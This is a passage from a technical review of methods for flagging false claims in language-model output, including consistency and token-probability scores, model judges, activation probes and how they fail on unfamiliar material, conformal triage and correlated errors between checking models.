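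A more refined method, called P(True), asks the model whether its answer is true and uses the probability it gives to the word "True" as the score. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested this method on five small open models with two multiple-choice tests, one of science questions and one built around common misconceptions. For Qwen-7B, the AUROC was 0.886 on the science questions but 0.667 on the misconceptions. A user who accepted the most confident answers first, with at most 10% of them wrong, could accept 46% of the science answers but only 0.3% of the answers on misconceptions.

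Other models did worse. For TinyLlama, the AUROC on the misconceptions was 0.363, so the score usually ranked right answers as riskier than wrong ones. For a small Qwen model, rewording the check raised the AUROC from 0.548 to 0.620. Phalod also found that on the misconceptions, the product of the word probabilities worked better for Qwen-7B than the self-check (0.742) and needed no second question. That comparison is slightly uneven, since Phalod also used the product to choose which answers to test it on.

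The two tests differ in more than the type of error, so they don't prove that misconceptions make self-checking harder. But a mistake in the training text could plausibly affect both a model's answer and its assessment of that answer.

### Model judges and the DECK grid

A model judge is a language model asked whether a segment is correct. If a different model wrote the segment, a judge that learned the right fact can catch a repeated error, however confident that model was. The judge is unlikely to catch a mistake that both models learned.

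*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) sorts wrong answers by consistency and token probability into four cells: Drift, Entrenched, Confabulation and Knotted. For each cell, it uses the strengths and weaknesses of these scores to predict which ones can detect the error.

| | Answers vary | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|
| High token probability | Drift: consistency scores and judges | Entrenched: only a judge from an independent provider |
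| Low token probability | Confabulation: consistency scores, token-probability scores and judges | Knotted: token-probability scores and judges |

Chauhan tested the predictions on Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using about 500 questions from each of four datasets. TriviaQA contains trivia, HaluEval contains questions curated to test for false answers, PopQA covers famous and obscure subjects, and SelfAware contains unanswerable questions. Chauhan used 15 scores, of which six were based on consistency, five on token probabilities (including P(True)) and four on judges. To fill the grid, Chauhan took the consistency score and the token-probability score with the highest AUROC for each model and dataset, and set each cut-off where it best separated right from wrong answers.

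In Llama's trivia answers, a second score catches some of the errors that the first misses, but not all of them. Of the 500 answers, 205 were wrong. The consistency score flagged 142 of these errors (69%), P(True) flagged 147, and together they flagged 170 (83%). Neither score flagged the other 35 errors (17%), which are in the Entrenched cell. Using both scores instead of the consistency score alone would also raise the number of answers to check from 200 to 263.

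Judges did find some repeated errors. On PopQA, a GPT-4o judge flagged about 65 of Llama's wrong answers that the consistency score missed, while the consistency score flagged about 25 that the judge missed.

But when GPT-4o wrote the trivia answers, the judges lost this advantage. The best judge had an AUROC of 0.651, compared with 0.653 for the best consistency score and 0.675 for P(True). For Llama's trivia answers, all three figures had been around 0.8. GPT-4o made fewer errors than Llama, but its errors were harder to detect with every kind of score. Chauhan attributes this to a larger share of a stronger model's errors being entrenched.

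Chauhan also predicted where different kinds of question would fall in the grid. For example, questions about popular subjects should produce entrenched errors, and questions about obscure ones should produce confabulations. The largest cell was one Chauhan had predicted in all 12 comparisons, or in 11 when the cut-offs were set on separate data. However, the test included right answers as well as wrong ones, which weakens the support for these predictions. Right answers also tend to be consistent and confident, so they land in the Entrenched cell too. That cell held 87% of Llama's answers about popular subjects, but many of those answers may have been correct.

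### Is there a universal blind spot?

The scores did worst on SelfAware's unanswerable questions. GPT-4o gave a direct answer to 91% of them, and 13 of the 15 scores had an AUROC below 0.5. P(True)'s AUROC dropped from 0.675 on trivia to 0.331. Chauhan calls this a universal blind spot of scores based on a model's output. If a model confidently repeats an invented answer, its answers agree and its word probabilities are high, and a judge has no better information.

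The evidence doesn't fully support such a broad claim. For these questions, Chauhan counted a response as correct if it contained a phrase such as "I don't know" or "no clear answer". The AUROC therefore measures how well a score separates admissions of ignorance from invented answers, not true claims from false ones. An admission of ignorance may well get a high risk score, for example because the model gives one in only some of its repeated answers. It's also unclear how a model should judge whether "I don't know" is true.

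Only 47 of GPT-4o's 500 responses counted as correct, so the estimates are imprecise. Of the 13 scores below 0.5, only four had a 95% confidence interval entirely below 0.5. Most of the others were compatible with chance, which would make them useless for triage but not misleading.

The grid also makes the inventions look more repetitive than the data support. Chauhan placed 72% of GPT-4o's responses and 71% of Gemini's in the Entrenched cell. For both models, the consistency score with the highest AUROC was "exact match", which counts only word-for-word repeats. Its AUROC was 0.499, and the other consistency scores did even worse. Exact match was 0 for every question, but the cut-off still put every response in the "same answer every time" column. The 72% and 71% therefore measure only how often token confidence was high. Of the three models, only Llama had a working consistency score on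 these questions, and about 35% of its responses varied.

Some scores for Llama were also slightly better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.587 for the best consistency score and 0.578 for the GPT-4o judge. Chauhan then trained probes on Llama's internal activations at four of its 32 layers to distinguish right from wrong trivia answers. On the unanswerable questions, the probe at the last layer had an AUROC of 0.43, while the probe at layer 8 had 0.63 (interval 0.51 to 0.73, corrected for testing four layers). The layer 8 result is too weak to rely on, but it suggests that the activations contain some information that the output lacks. Chauhan therefore claims a blind spot only for scores based on output.

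Chauhan recommends that systems identify unanswerable questions before scoring and either refuse them or search for information. A team checking a finished report could similarly use a fixed rule, such as sending every claim about a person's private motives to a checker, whatever its risk score.

### Errors that survive rephrasing

Asking a question in different words is a tougher test than repeating it. Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B factual questions in up to 30 rephrasings, with several sets of instructions and several levels of randomness. They sorted the errors into three kinds:

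- a correctable error, if at least one version of the question produced the right answer
- expressed uncertainty, if no version produced the right answer but at least one produced an admission such as "I don't know"
- a persistent error, if every version produced a wrong answer with no sign of doubt

About ten rephrasings were enough for fairly stable labels. For the median correctable error, only 17% of rephrasings produced the right answer with Gemma and 13% with Llama. Someone who asks a question ten different ways has a good chance of getting the right answer at least once, but the most common answer may still be wrong.

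Kim and colleagues then tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting errors, including seven uncertainty-based detectors. They sorted the errors twice, the second time with an added instruction that let the models say "I don't know". The table shows how common each kind of error was and how many the seven detectors missed on average.

| Kind of error | Share of errors, without and with the option | Missed, without and with the option |
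|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 36%, then 4% | 34.2%, then 50.4% |
| Correctable | 62%, then 64% | 35.6%, then 35.9% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2%, then 32% | 22.9%, then 30.8% |

The share of persistent errors that the detectors missed rose from 34.2% to 50.4% because the extra instruction changed which errors counted as persistent. The detectors didn't get worse, since they received only the original questions both times. Most of the errors that had seemed persistent were reclassified as expressed uncertainty, because the model now answered at least once that it didn't know. The detectors missed half of the few that remained, which the model stated without doubt even when it was allowed not to answer.

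The standard deviation around that average was 33.5 percentage points, so some detectors missed far fewer than half and others far more. Miss rates also depend on the threshold, since a detector set to flag every answer would miss nothing.

Persistent errors were rare by this stage. Out of 100 wrong answers, about 4 were persistent, and the detectors would miss about 2 of them. About 64 were correctable, and the detectors would miss about 23. So for these two small models, most of the missed errors were ones that a different wording could have corrected. That may change as models get better at answering "I don't know", because Kim and colleagues expect the remaining errors to be mostly confident ones.

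Among the uncertainty-based detectors, those using a model's internal activations did best on persistent errors, and those using verbal expressions of doubt did worst. This ranking is tentative because the first group contained only four methods and the second only two, with one method in both.

### Two meanings of "confabulation"

Kim and colleagues call persistent errors "confabulations", while Farquhar and colleagues use the same word for errors that vary arbitrarily. The definitions differ even though Yarin Gal co-wrote both papers.

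An error can be a confabulation under one definition and not the other. The sotorasib error is a confabulation for Farquhar and colleagues because the answer kept changing. Kim and colleagues would call it a "semantic illusion", their term for a correctable error, because the model sometimes got it right. If a model says the Great Wall is visible from the Moon however the question is worded, the error is a confabulation for Kim and colleagues but not for Farquhar and colleagues. An error can also fit both definitions, as when a model gives a different wrong date each time it is asked for someone's birthday. Chauhan's definition is narrower still because it requires answers that vary and have low token probabilities.

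The claim that semantic entropy detects confabulations is therefore well supported if "confabulation" is used as Farquhar and colleagues intended. A reader using Kim and colleagues' definition would expect the score to detect persistent misconceptions, which it fails to do.

### Agreement and truth

In *Position*, Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue that most uncertainty scores for language models are a form of clustering, meaning they group items by similarity without determining which group is correct. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning. Other methods link similar answers and use the links to estimate the number of distinct meanings. P(True), they argue, tests whether an answer lies in a region of the model's internal activations associated with high confidence. On this view, all these scores measure a model's internal consistency, which can be high even when its answer is false.

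Semantic entropy cannot detect an error that the model repeats consistently, because its formula gives ten identical answers a score of 0 whether they are right or wrong. The evidence that P(True) misses confident errors is weaker. Chen and colleagues show a plot in which the activations for high-scoring and low-scoring answers form separate groups, but a score that tracked the truth perfectly could produce the same plot.

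Chen and colleagues also found that different scores flag different answers as risky. In one test, the riskiest 10% by semantic entropy and the riskiest 10% by P(True) shared only about 15% of their answers, when two random lists would share 10%. They treat this as a sign that the scores are unreliable. The low overlap also suggests that the scores don't all measure the same thing, which makes it harder to dismiss them all with one argument.

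Chen and colleagues argue that an uncertainty score is of little use to someone who wants to filter out errors if it reports a model's misplaced confidence, however accurately. They are answering the objection that a score should report the model's confidence even when it is misplaced, and that the fault then lies with the model. Their reply is right for triage, because checkers need to find false claims.

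When a model's answers agree, they are often true. Semantic entropy's average AUROC of 0.790 means that the score ranked many errors usefully. But Chen and colleagues argue that easy cases dominate such averages, and they suggest also calculating AUROC for only the answers that a score rates as safe. A consistency score can put most errors at the top of the queue and still leave repeated errors at the bottom, so its value depends on how common repeated errors are in the material.

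The argument also doesn't apply to every score. Chen and colleagues exempt token-level entropy, comparisons between separately trained models, and supervised scores, which learn from answers already marked right or wrong. Token-level entropy can still miss confidently worded errors, but supervised scores can learn signs of error other than disagreement.

In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) trained probes for four small models. Many of Qwen3-4B's trivia answers had a semantic entropy of 0, including wrong ones. The probe's scores for those answers varied, and it often gave the wrong ones higher risk scores.

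The probe had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy for Qwen (0.888 against 0.844) but a lower one for Llama (0.813 against 0.884). Combining the two usually worked better than using entropy alone. The clearest exception was a difficult set of medical questions, where adding the probe didn't reliably help users keep the error rate at a chosen level. All of these tests used short answers. Each probe also needed labeled examples, so a team would have to check some answers before the probe could produce a score.

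External checks avoid the problem differently. Chen and colleagues recommend splitting a text into single claims and checking each one against search results or databases, or with proof-checking software for mathematics. Looking up a reference in a database is one such check.

### Choosing a check for each kind of error

Sometimes a model's answer should follow a document that the user supplied. If the document gives 2001 as the year Google was founded and the model's summary gives 1998, the summary misreports the document, even though 1998 is correct. Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, tested six open models and found that semantic entropy worked for gaps in knowledge but generally failed on such contradictions. Scores based on attention, the internal weights that control how much each earlier word influences the next one, did better when they measured attention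 to the supplied text.

The table lists the risk scores most likely to help with each kind of error, along with a check that works whatever the score.

| Kind of error | Risk scores that may help | Check that doesn't depend on a score |
|---|---|---|
| A different wrong answer each time | Consistency scores | Look up the fact |
| The same wrong answer with low token probabilities | Token-probability scores, model judges | Look up the fact |
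| The same wrong answer with high token probabilities | Judges from another provider, probes trained on marked answers | Look up the fact in an independent source |
| A wrong answer that rephrasing can correct | Consistency scores based on rephrased questions | Look up the fact |
| A confident answer to an unanswerable question | None that worked reliably in Chauhan's tests | Send such claims to a person by a fixed rule |
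| A contradiction of a supplied document | Scores based on attention to the document | Compare the claim with the document |
| An invented reference | Consistency of repeated answers about its authors | Look up every detail in a database |
| An omission | None | Compare the output with a log or a list of required points |

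## Testing a risk score before relying on it for new material

A risk score that ranks errors well on one kind of material can fail on another. Chauhan's last-layer probe, for example, was trained on trivia answers and did worse than chance on unanswerable questions. "Distribution shift" means a difference between the material used to build a score and the material it is later applied to. By 2020, before today's language models, researchers had reported the problem in image classifiers and question-answering software.

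Triage makes the problem hard to notice, because a team uses its score on documents that nobody has marked.

### What can change

The inputs to a risk score can change after testing. For example, a team might test its score on one-line answers and then use it on reports full of long paragraphs and tables.

The error rate can change too. Suppose the team with the 1,000-claim report had used a fixed threshold, which flagged 60 of the 100 false claims and 140 of the 900 true ones. The next report covers a harder subject, and 200 of its 1,000 claims are false. If the score flags the same proportions of false and true claims, the checkers receive 120 false claims and about 124 true ones. The remaining 756 claims include 80 false ones, so the elusion rate has risen from 5% to 10.6%, even though the score separates true from false claims as well as before.

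Error rates can vary widely even within one task. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combines several collections of AI output in which people marked the unsupported words. In summaries, the share of unsupported words ranged from 3% in one collection to 46.6% in another, partly because different models wrote the summaries and annotators followed different guidelines. One detector did best where errors were common, but it flagged so much text that it was nearly useless where they were rare.

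Finally, the link between the signal and correctness can change. A model writing biographies from memory may often invent exact dates, so a probe could learn to treat an exact date as a warning sign. If the model then writes a report with dates copied from a table, the probe would send some of the most reliable claims to the checkers.

### How far probes fall on unfamiliar material

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, built a set of tests called ProbeDrift to measure how probes cope with increasingly unfamiliar material. They trained over 2,000 probes, and their main results cover two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Each test dataset has five training sets, nearly always of 1,800 examples. For trivia questions, these are:

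- other questions from the same trivia dataset
- a mix of nine other datasets, covering both questions and summaries
- one other question dataset, about medicine
- three datasets of summaries
- one dataset of summaries, of chat conversations

To measure a probe's ranking, the researchers removed answers one at a time, starting with the riskiest, and tracked the average correctness of those left. A good ranking makes this average rise quickly, so the area under the curve is large. The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) compares that area with the areas for a random order and a perfect one:

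PRR = (area for the score − area for random order) / (area for perfect order − area for random order)

If the three areas are 0.89, 0.80 and 0.95, the PRR is 0.09 / 0.15 = 0.6. A perfect ranking has a PRR of 1, while a random ranking has a PRR of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5. A negative PRR means the ranking is worse than chance. Like AUROC, the PRR averages over every possible checking budget.

The table shows the results for Llama, averaged over three datasets of short answers and three of longer ones. The probe used activations from the model's middle layer. The baseline was the probability the model assigned to its whole answer, which needs no training and so stays the same in every row. AlignScore, a program that estimates how well an answer agrees with a reference answer, was the main measure of correctness. In the last column, GPT-5 judged the test answers instead.

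| Training material | Short answers, probe | Short answers, baseline | Long answers, probe | Long answers, probe, judged by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Nine other datasets | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| One dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

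On short answers, the probe beat the baseline only when its training and test questions came from the same dataset. Stacey and colleagues also tested ten other methods, and only one beat the baseline on short answers from unfamiliar datasets. That method combined a probe with the baseline and beat it in only one setting, by 0.59 to 0.57.

However, the baseline did not work on longer text. Its PRR on long answers was −0.01 for Llama and −0.10 for Gemma. Even these answers were far shorter than a report, averaging 37.5 words compared with 2.1 for the short ones.

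The rows are only a rough scale of difficulty. Training on medical questions left the probe with a lower PRR on short answers than training on summaries did, even though the task was the same. The researchers note that the settings also differ in answer length, subject and variety. Each figure comes from one training run. In a smaller set of repeated runs on a different task, the results had a standard deviation of 0.05. The drop from the first row to the last three is much larger than that, but the differences among the last three may not be meaningful.

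The long-answer results also depend on how correctness is measured. Stacey and colleagues trained another probe on GPT-5's judgments. When GPT-5 also judged the test answers, the probe's PRR on medical research questions was 0.69 after training on the same dataset, 0.31 after training on the nine others and 0.46 after training on summaries. When AlignScore was used to judge the same tests, the figures were −0.08, −0.11 and 0.13. The two measures evidently rate long answers differently. One of the researchers compared 50 pairs of news summaries by hand and agreed somewhat more with GPT-5 than with AlignScore, but the sample was too small to be conclusive.

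Some design choices affected performance much more on new material than on familiar material. For example, a probe can use the average activation over all the words of an answer or only the activation at the last word. The PRRs were 0.58 and 0.57 respectively when the training and test data came from the same dataset, but 0.25 and 0.09 when the training data came from a different task. The choice of layer had a similar effect. A team that compares probes only on familiar material could therefore unknowingly pick one that works poorly on new material. Collecting more of the same training data may not help much, since four times as many examples raised Llama's PRR after a change of task only from 0.30 to 0.32.

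### Why the link breaks

When the material changes, the activations still contain information about errors, but the pattern that separates right answers from wrong ones is different. Stacey and colleagues found that simple probes still worked if they were trained on the new material.

In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) measured this pattern in three models and three datasets. They subtracted the average activation for true answers from the average for false ones to get a direction in activation space. Removing that direction from the data lowered a simple probe's average AUROC from 0.928 to 0.499, so the probe depended almost entirely on the direction.

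Lee and colleagues then compared directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Directions from two halves of the same dataset, split by question category, had a similarity of about 0.85, while those from different datasets had a similarity of about 0.12. They conclude that different kinds of error have different directions. But the two halves also shared a format and a set of labelling rules, so format could explain these results instead.

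Under either explanation, a probe needs examples from the new material, and a modest number may not be enough. With Mistral-7B, a probe adapted to a new dataset using 500 labelled examples reached an average AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.93 for a probe trained fully on that dataset. The adapted probe is less than halfway from chance (0.50) to the full result, although Lee and colleagues describe this as a rapid recovery.

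The main experiments used ready-made true and false answers rather than answers the models had written. In a small test with Qwen2.5-7B, the direction learned from ready-made answers had an AUROC of 0.477 on the model's own answers. Testing a risk score on ready-made answers therefore can't replace testing it on answers the model writes.

### A detector that recognised the task

A score can also look good because it relies on a shortcut. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, examined detectors that use a model's activations or attention. They started with RAGTruth, a dataset with three tasks: answering questions from a passage, summarising news, and describing a business from structured data. In one description, a model said a restaurant had free WiFi when the data listed none.

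The error rates differed greatly between tasks. For Llama-2-7B, 86% of the business descriptions contained an error, compared with 52% of the answers and 46% of the summaries. Dubanowska and colleagues therefore tried a rule that ignores the model's output and labels every business description wrong and everything else right. Its AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.73 to 0.75 for the leading detector, ReDeEP, and 0.70 and 0.71 for two trained probes.

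The version of ReDeEP with the overall AUROC of 0.73 scored 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on business descriptions when each task was scored separately. Much of its apparent skill came from distinguishing the tasks. A simple probe could identify the business descriptions perfectly from the activations, probably because their prompts contained data in a distinctive format. A detector could easily use the same cue, though this doesn't prove that ReDeEP did.

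Such a score would put business descriptions at the top of the triage queue, which is useful when a batch mixes all three tasks. In a batch of only business descriptions, it would be no better than picking at random.

The detectors then performed near chance on new data. Dubanowska and colleagues trained or tuned five of them on RAGTruth and tested them on questions about Wikipedia passages, where their AUROCs were between 0.48 and 0.55. These results are worse than ProbeDrift's for short answers. One possible reason is that the simple probes Dubanowska and colleagues tested used only the last word's activation, a choice that performed poorly in ProbeDrift when the task changed.

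### Probes that carried over between models

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) report much better transfer in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They trained probes to detect invented entities, such as names, dates and citations, in long answers. To get training labels, they had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each entity. This labeling method was imperfect. In a test with planted errors, it found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

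For each of five models, the researchers trained a probe together with small adjustments to the model's weights. They tested every probe on text from the other four models, and the AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the result on text from the probe's own model. The probes also worked on medical questions not seen in training. The AUROC there was about 0.90 for both Llama models tested, the same as on the familiar prompts.

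These results are compatible with the failures because the tests changed different things. Obeso and colleagues ran the other model's text through the model the probe was trained on, so the probe still received a familiar kind of activation. Every model also answered similar prompts, and the probe was used to detect the same type of error. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern. A detector trained only on GPT-4o-mini's mathematics answers worked on other models' mathematics answers, but tests on code suggested it needed broader training data.

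Applying a probe directly to another model's activations is a much harder test. Deng, Fang and colleagues (*CHORD*, 2026) converted two models' activations to a common format, trained detectors on one model's and tested them on the other's. The AUROCs were 0.47 to 0.52, or about chance. Detectors based on the relationships between words' activations did better, at 0.62 to 0.67, but semantic entropy reached about 0.75 without any training. A team that changes its writing model can therefore keep the old model as a reader for its probe, but it shouldn't simply attach the old probe to the new model.

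Stacey and colleagues used ProbeDrift's tasks to test the probes that Obeso and colleagues had released. The probes' average PRR was 0.38 on short answers, below the baseline's 0.57, and −0.02 on long ones. The test was somewhat unfair to the probes because it treated each answer as a single entity. Also, two of the three long-answer datasets consisted of summaries, in which an error can contradict the source document without involving an invented name or date.

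Changing the task doesn't always cause failure. The same type of probe had an AUROC of about 0.88 on mathematics problems, even though it was trained only on entities. However, the researchers scored each solution by its riskiest word, so longer solutions had more chances of a high score. If wrong solutions tended to be longer, this would have raised the AUROC. A team can't assume that its own change of task will turn out as well.

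A risk score can also become less accurate when the length of the text changes. Obeso and colleagues found that on long text, probes trained on short answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long text. On short answers, probes trained on long text trailed those trained on short answers by less than 0.05. A team that checks long reports should therefore label long reports, even though short answers take less work to label.

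### When an overall guarantee hides missed cases

Some triage systems come with a statistical guarantee. Conformal prediction turns a model's score into a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It needs a sample of cases with known answers from the same population as the new cases. For each known case, software calculates a misfit, such as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer. For a 90% rate, it sets a threshold near the 90th percentile of these misfits. The set for a new case includes every answer whose misfit is at or below the threshold.

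In conformal triage, the system releases a case without review if the case's prediction set contains only the low-risk answer. A person reviews every other case, including those where the set contains both answers or neither.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, tested this with models that predicted death within 24 months in lung cancer patients. They applied models trained on one group of patients to another group with a lower death rate, where 28 of 123 patients (22.8%) died. In each of 200 random splits of these 123 patients, they used 31 to adjust the predictions to the new death rate, 31 to set the threshold and 61 to test the result.

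The adjustment reduced the review rate of the system based on clinical data from 100% to 42.5%, and the sets still contained the right answer for 91% of patients. However, of the patients who died, the system released 39% without review. About 15% of all released patients died, which is the elusion rate in this setting.

The guarantee held, because it covers all patients together. If sets may be wrong for 10% of patients and 22.8% of patients die, every wrong set could in principle belong to a patient who dies. The share of deaths that the sets must include is then only

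1 − 0.10 / 0.228 ≈ 0.56

This protection weakens as deaths become rarer. At a death rate of 10% or less, the formula guarantees nothing about them. Likewise, a conformal method with 90% coverage would guarantee nothing about the false claims in a report where 5% of the claims are false.

A second model, based on medical images, also ranked patients poorly, though the adjustment made almost no difference to it. Both before and after the adjustment, the system reviewed 48% of patients and released 41% of those who died. Releasing the same number of patients at random would have released about 52% of those who died, so the model's ranking was only slightly better than chance.

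With separate thresholds for patients who died and patients who survived, the clinical system released only 1.7% of the patients who died without review, down from 39%, but it sent 96% of all patients to review. At a 90% target, the method needs at least nine known deaths to set a threshold for deaths, and the 31 calibration patients included only seven on average. With fewer than nine, the system can't rule out death for anyone, so it releases nobody. In a report where 5% of claims are false, a team would have to label about 180 random claims to expect nine false ones.

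The study was small, used old records, and excluded patients whose outcome after 24 months was unknown. The 39% figure therefore can't be generalized to other systems, but the arithmetic that makes the guarantee weak applies to any rare error.

### A test before use

The first step is to hold out whole topics or document types from training. If a team divides claims at random, claims from the same document end up in both the training and test data, and the test covers only familiar material. A team that expects to check legal, medical and financial reports could build the score on two of these types and test it on the third, then repeat this with each of the other types held out. Stacey and colleagues recommend testing both mild and large shifts, and both short and long answers.

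The score should then be compared with simpler baselines. For a probe, token probability is an obvious one, as is a rule that uses only the document type, like the one that nearly matched ReDeEP. Separate results for each document type will show whether the score identifies errors or only the types of document where errors are common.

A general model judge is also worth including. Huang and Lane compared a detector trained on RAGTruth with GPT-5-mini, which had instructions but no special training. They scored both by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are correct. On answers to questions about a passage, a task the detector had trained on, it scored 0.87 and GPT-5-mini scored 0.60. On biographies, which it had not trained on, the detector scored 0.35 and GPT-5-mini scored 0.53.

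Next, the team should check the claims the score ranks as safest, because confident errors can remain there even when the overall AUROC is good. The team can apply its planned checking budget to the labelled test claims and calculate the capture rate and the elusion rate. It can also compare the error rate in the safest tenth with the rate in the whole set. If the two are similar, a low score does not justify skipping a claim.

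Before using the score on a new kind of document, the team needs a small random sample of claims from those documents. People should label the claims by checking them against sources, because ProbeDrift's results varied with the automatic measure of correctness. A sample of 300 claims with an error rate of 10% would contain about 30 errors. If the score put 18 of them in the checking queue, the estimated capture rate would be 60%, with a margin of roughly 18 percentage points. The team could use this estimate to detect a score that has stopped working, but not to choose between two scores with similar capture rates.

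If the team also uses local labels to retrain the score or set a threshold, it needs other labels for the test, because a score can look better than it is on cases used to tune it. Li and colleagues separated their patients for this reason.

A score that fails on new material can sometimes still be used with a fallback. Stacey and colleagues tested one that measures how far each answer's activations lie from the training data. If an answer is further away than half of the training examples, the method uses only the baseline. For nearer answers, it combines the baseline with the probe. On Llama's short answers, the fallback's PRR was 0.66 on familiar material and never fell below the baseline's 0.57 elsewhere. On long answers, the fallback didn't work because the baseline was no better than chance. In that case, a team could use external checks or check more of the document.

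A passed test applies only to the conditions it covered. The team should repeat it when:

- a different model, or a new version of the same model, writes the documents
- the documents cover a new subject, follow a new template or serve a different purpose
- the documents or the model's inputs become much longer, since *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes struggle with long inputs and conversations of several turns
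- the share of segments above the risk threshold changes sharply
- checkers start to find many more or many fewer errors in the segments they receive
- random samples of unchecked segments contain more errors than the test predicted

The score can flag the same share of segments as before even when its signal no longer predicts which ones are correct.

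## Errors that two models both accept

When a team can't rely on a model's own confidence, it can use a second model as a check. Software compares the two models' answers, sends the segment to a person if they differ, and lets it through if they match. Alternatively, the second model can judge the first model's answer and accept or reject it. Both methods can catch some errors that the first model repeats with complete confidence.

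Checking one model's claims with a second model fails when both accept the same false claim, which is called false agreement. Nobody then checks the claim, and it looks safer because it has passed two models. How much a second model helps therefore depends on how often the two make the same mistakes.

### The false agreement formula

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) calculate false agreement from each model's error rate and the correlation between their errors. All these rates are shares of the false claims only, so a model with a 10% error rate accepts one false claim in ten. The formula excludes true claims that a model wrongly rejects, because those cause unnecessary checks rather than missed errors.

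For each false claim, let E₁ be 1 if the first model accepts it and 0 if it doesn't, and let E₂ be the same for the second model. The averages of E₁ and E₂ are the error rates p₁ and p₂. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both models accept the claim, so its average is the false agreement rate. Covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages, which gives

covariance = false agreement rate − p₁p₂

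The covariance also equals the correlation ρ multiplied by the two standard deviations. A quantity that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Therefore

false agreement rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap we would expect if the errors were independent. The second is the extra overlap from the models' tendency to fail on the same claims.

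Ten reports like the 1,000-claim example would contain 1,000 false claims. Suppose the first model accepts 100 of them (10%) and the second accepts 50 (5%). If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the false agreement rate is 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.300 × 0.218 ≈ 0.025, so both models accept about 25 of the false claims.

| Correlation between errors | False claims both models accept | False agreement rate | Share of the second model's 50 errors that disagreement exposes |
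|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.3 | about 25 | about 2.5% | about half |
| 0.69, the maximum | 50 | 5% | 0% |

The maximum is 5% because the models can't both accept more false claims than the more accurate one accepts alone. At a correlation of 0.3, the less accurate model rejects only about half of the false claims that the more accurate one accepts. The two error rates are the same in every row, so a reader can't tell from them whether the second check is nearly useless or very good.

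In triage, the first model has usually written the report, so it has already accepted every false claim in it. In that case p₁ is 1, the correlation term is zero, and the false agreement rate is p₂, the share of the writer's false claims that the second model accepts. Misconceptions common to both models raise p₂. A second model that accepts 5% of the false claims in a standard test may accept many more of those written by a similar model, so a team should measure p₂ on the writer's own errors. Gorbett and colleagues used ready-made claims and note that errors may be more correlated when one model checks another's text.

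### How many errors real models share

The study covered 15 open models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Qwen and GPT-J families. The claims came from five datasets, which included simple factual statements, common misconceptions, questions about passages and film reviews. Gorbett and colleagues compared 498 combinations of two models and a dataset. They took each model's verdict from the probability it gave to "Yes" when asked whether a claim was true, and separately from a probe on its activations.

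When outputs and probes were set to accept the same share of claims, pairs of outputs both accepted 13.3% of the false claims, and pairs of probes both accepted 9.1%. The probes did better because they made fewer errors, not because their errors were more independent. The overlap expected from independent errors (the product of the two error rates) fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the additional overlap due to correlation barely changed, from 4.0% to 3.7%. On average, disagreement between probes exposed only about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors.

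Choosing models from different families helped little. The correlation between errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, though the rise disappeared when the researchers left out families with only one model.

The formula shows why the effect is small. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. False agreement is then 4% + 4.8% = 8.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.2 cuts it to 7.2%, while lowering both error rates to 15% instead cuts it to about 6.1%. A more accurate judge from the same family can therefore be a better choice than a weaker one from another family. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% between individual pairs, so a team learns much more from testing its own pair than from knowing who made the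 models.

Gorbett and colleagues also trained detectors to find the false claims among those that both probes accepted. The better type's AUROC fell from 0.82 on held-out claims from its training dataset to 0.64 on a new dataset, and the other type's fell from 0.73 to 0.66. When a detector trained on another dataset ranked the claims about common misconceptions by risk, 40% of those in the riskiest tenth were false, compared with 36% in a random selection. These detectors fail on new material much as ordinary probes do, and they need the same local testing.

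Combining both models' activations gave no advantage over using those of the better model alone. An ordinary probe trained to separate true from false claims did better than the detector of shared errors, with an AUROC of 0.90 within a dataset. A team with labelled examples from its own documents should probably use them to build one good probe rather than a shared-error detector.

### A lower bound from opposite claims

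Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove, without that knowledge, that two models share some errors. Software shows each model two opposite claims, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. Exactly one is true, so if both models accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim. The share of claim pairs for which this happens is a lower bound on the false agreement rate.

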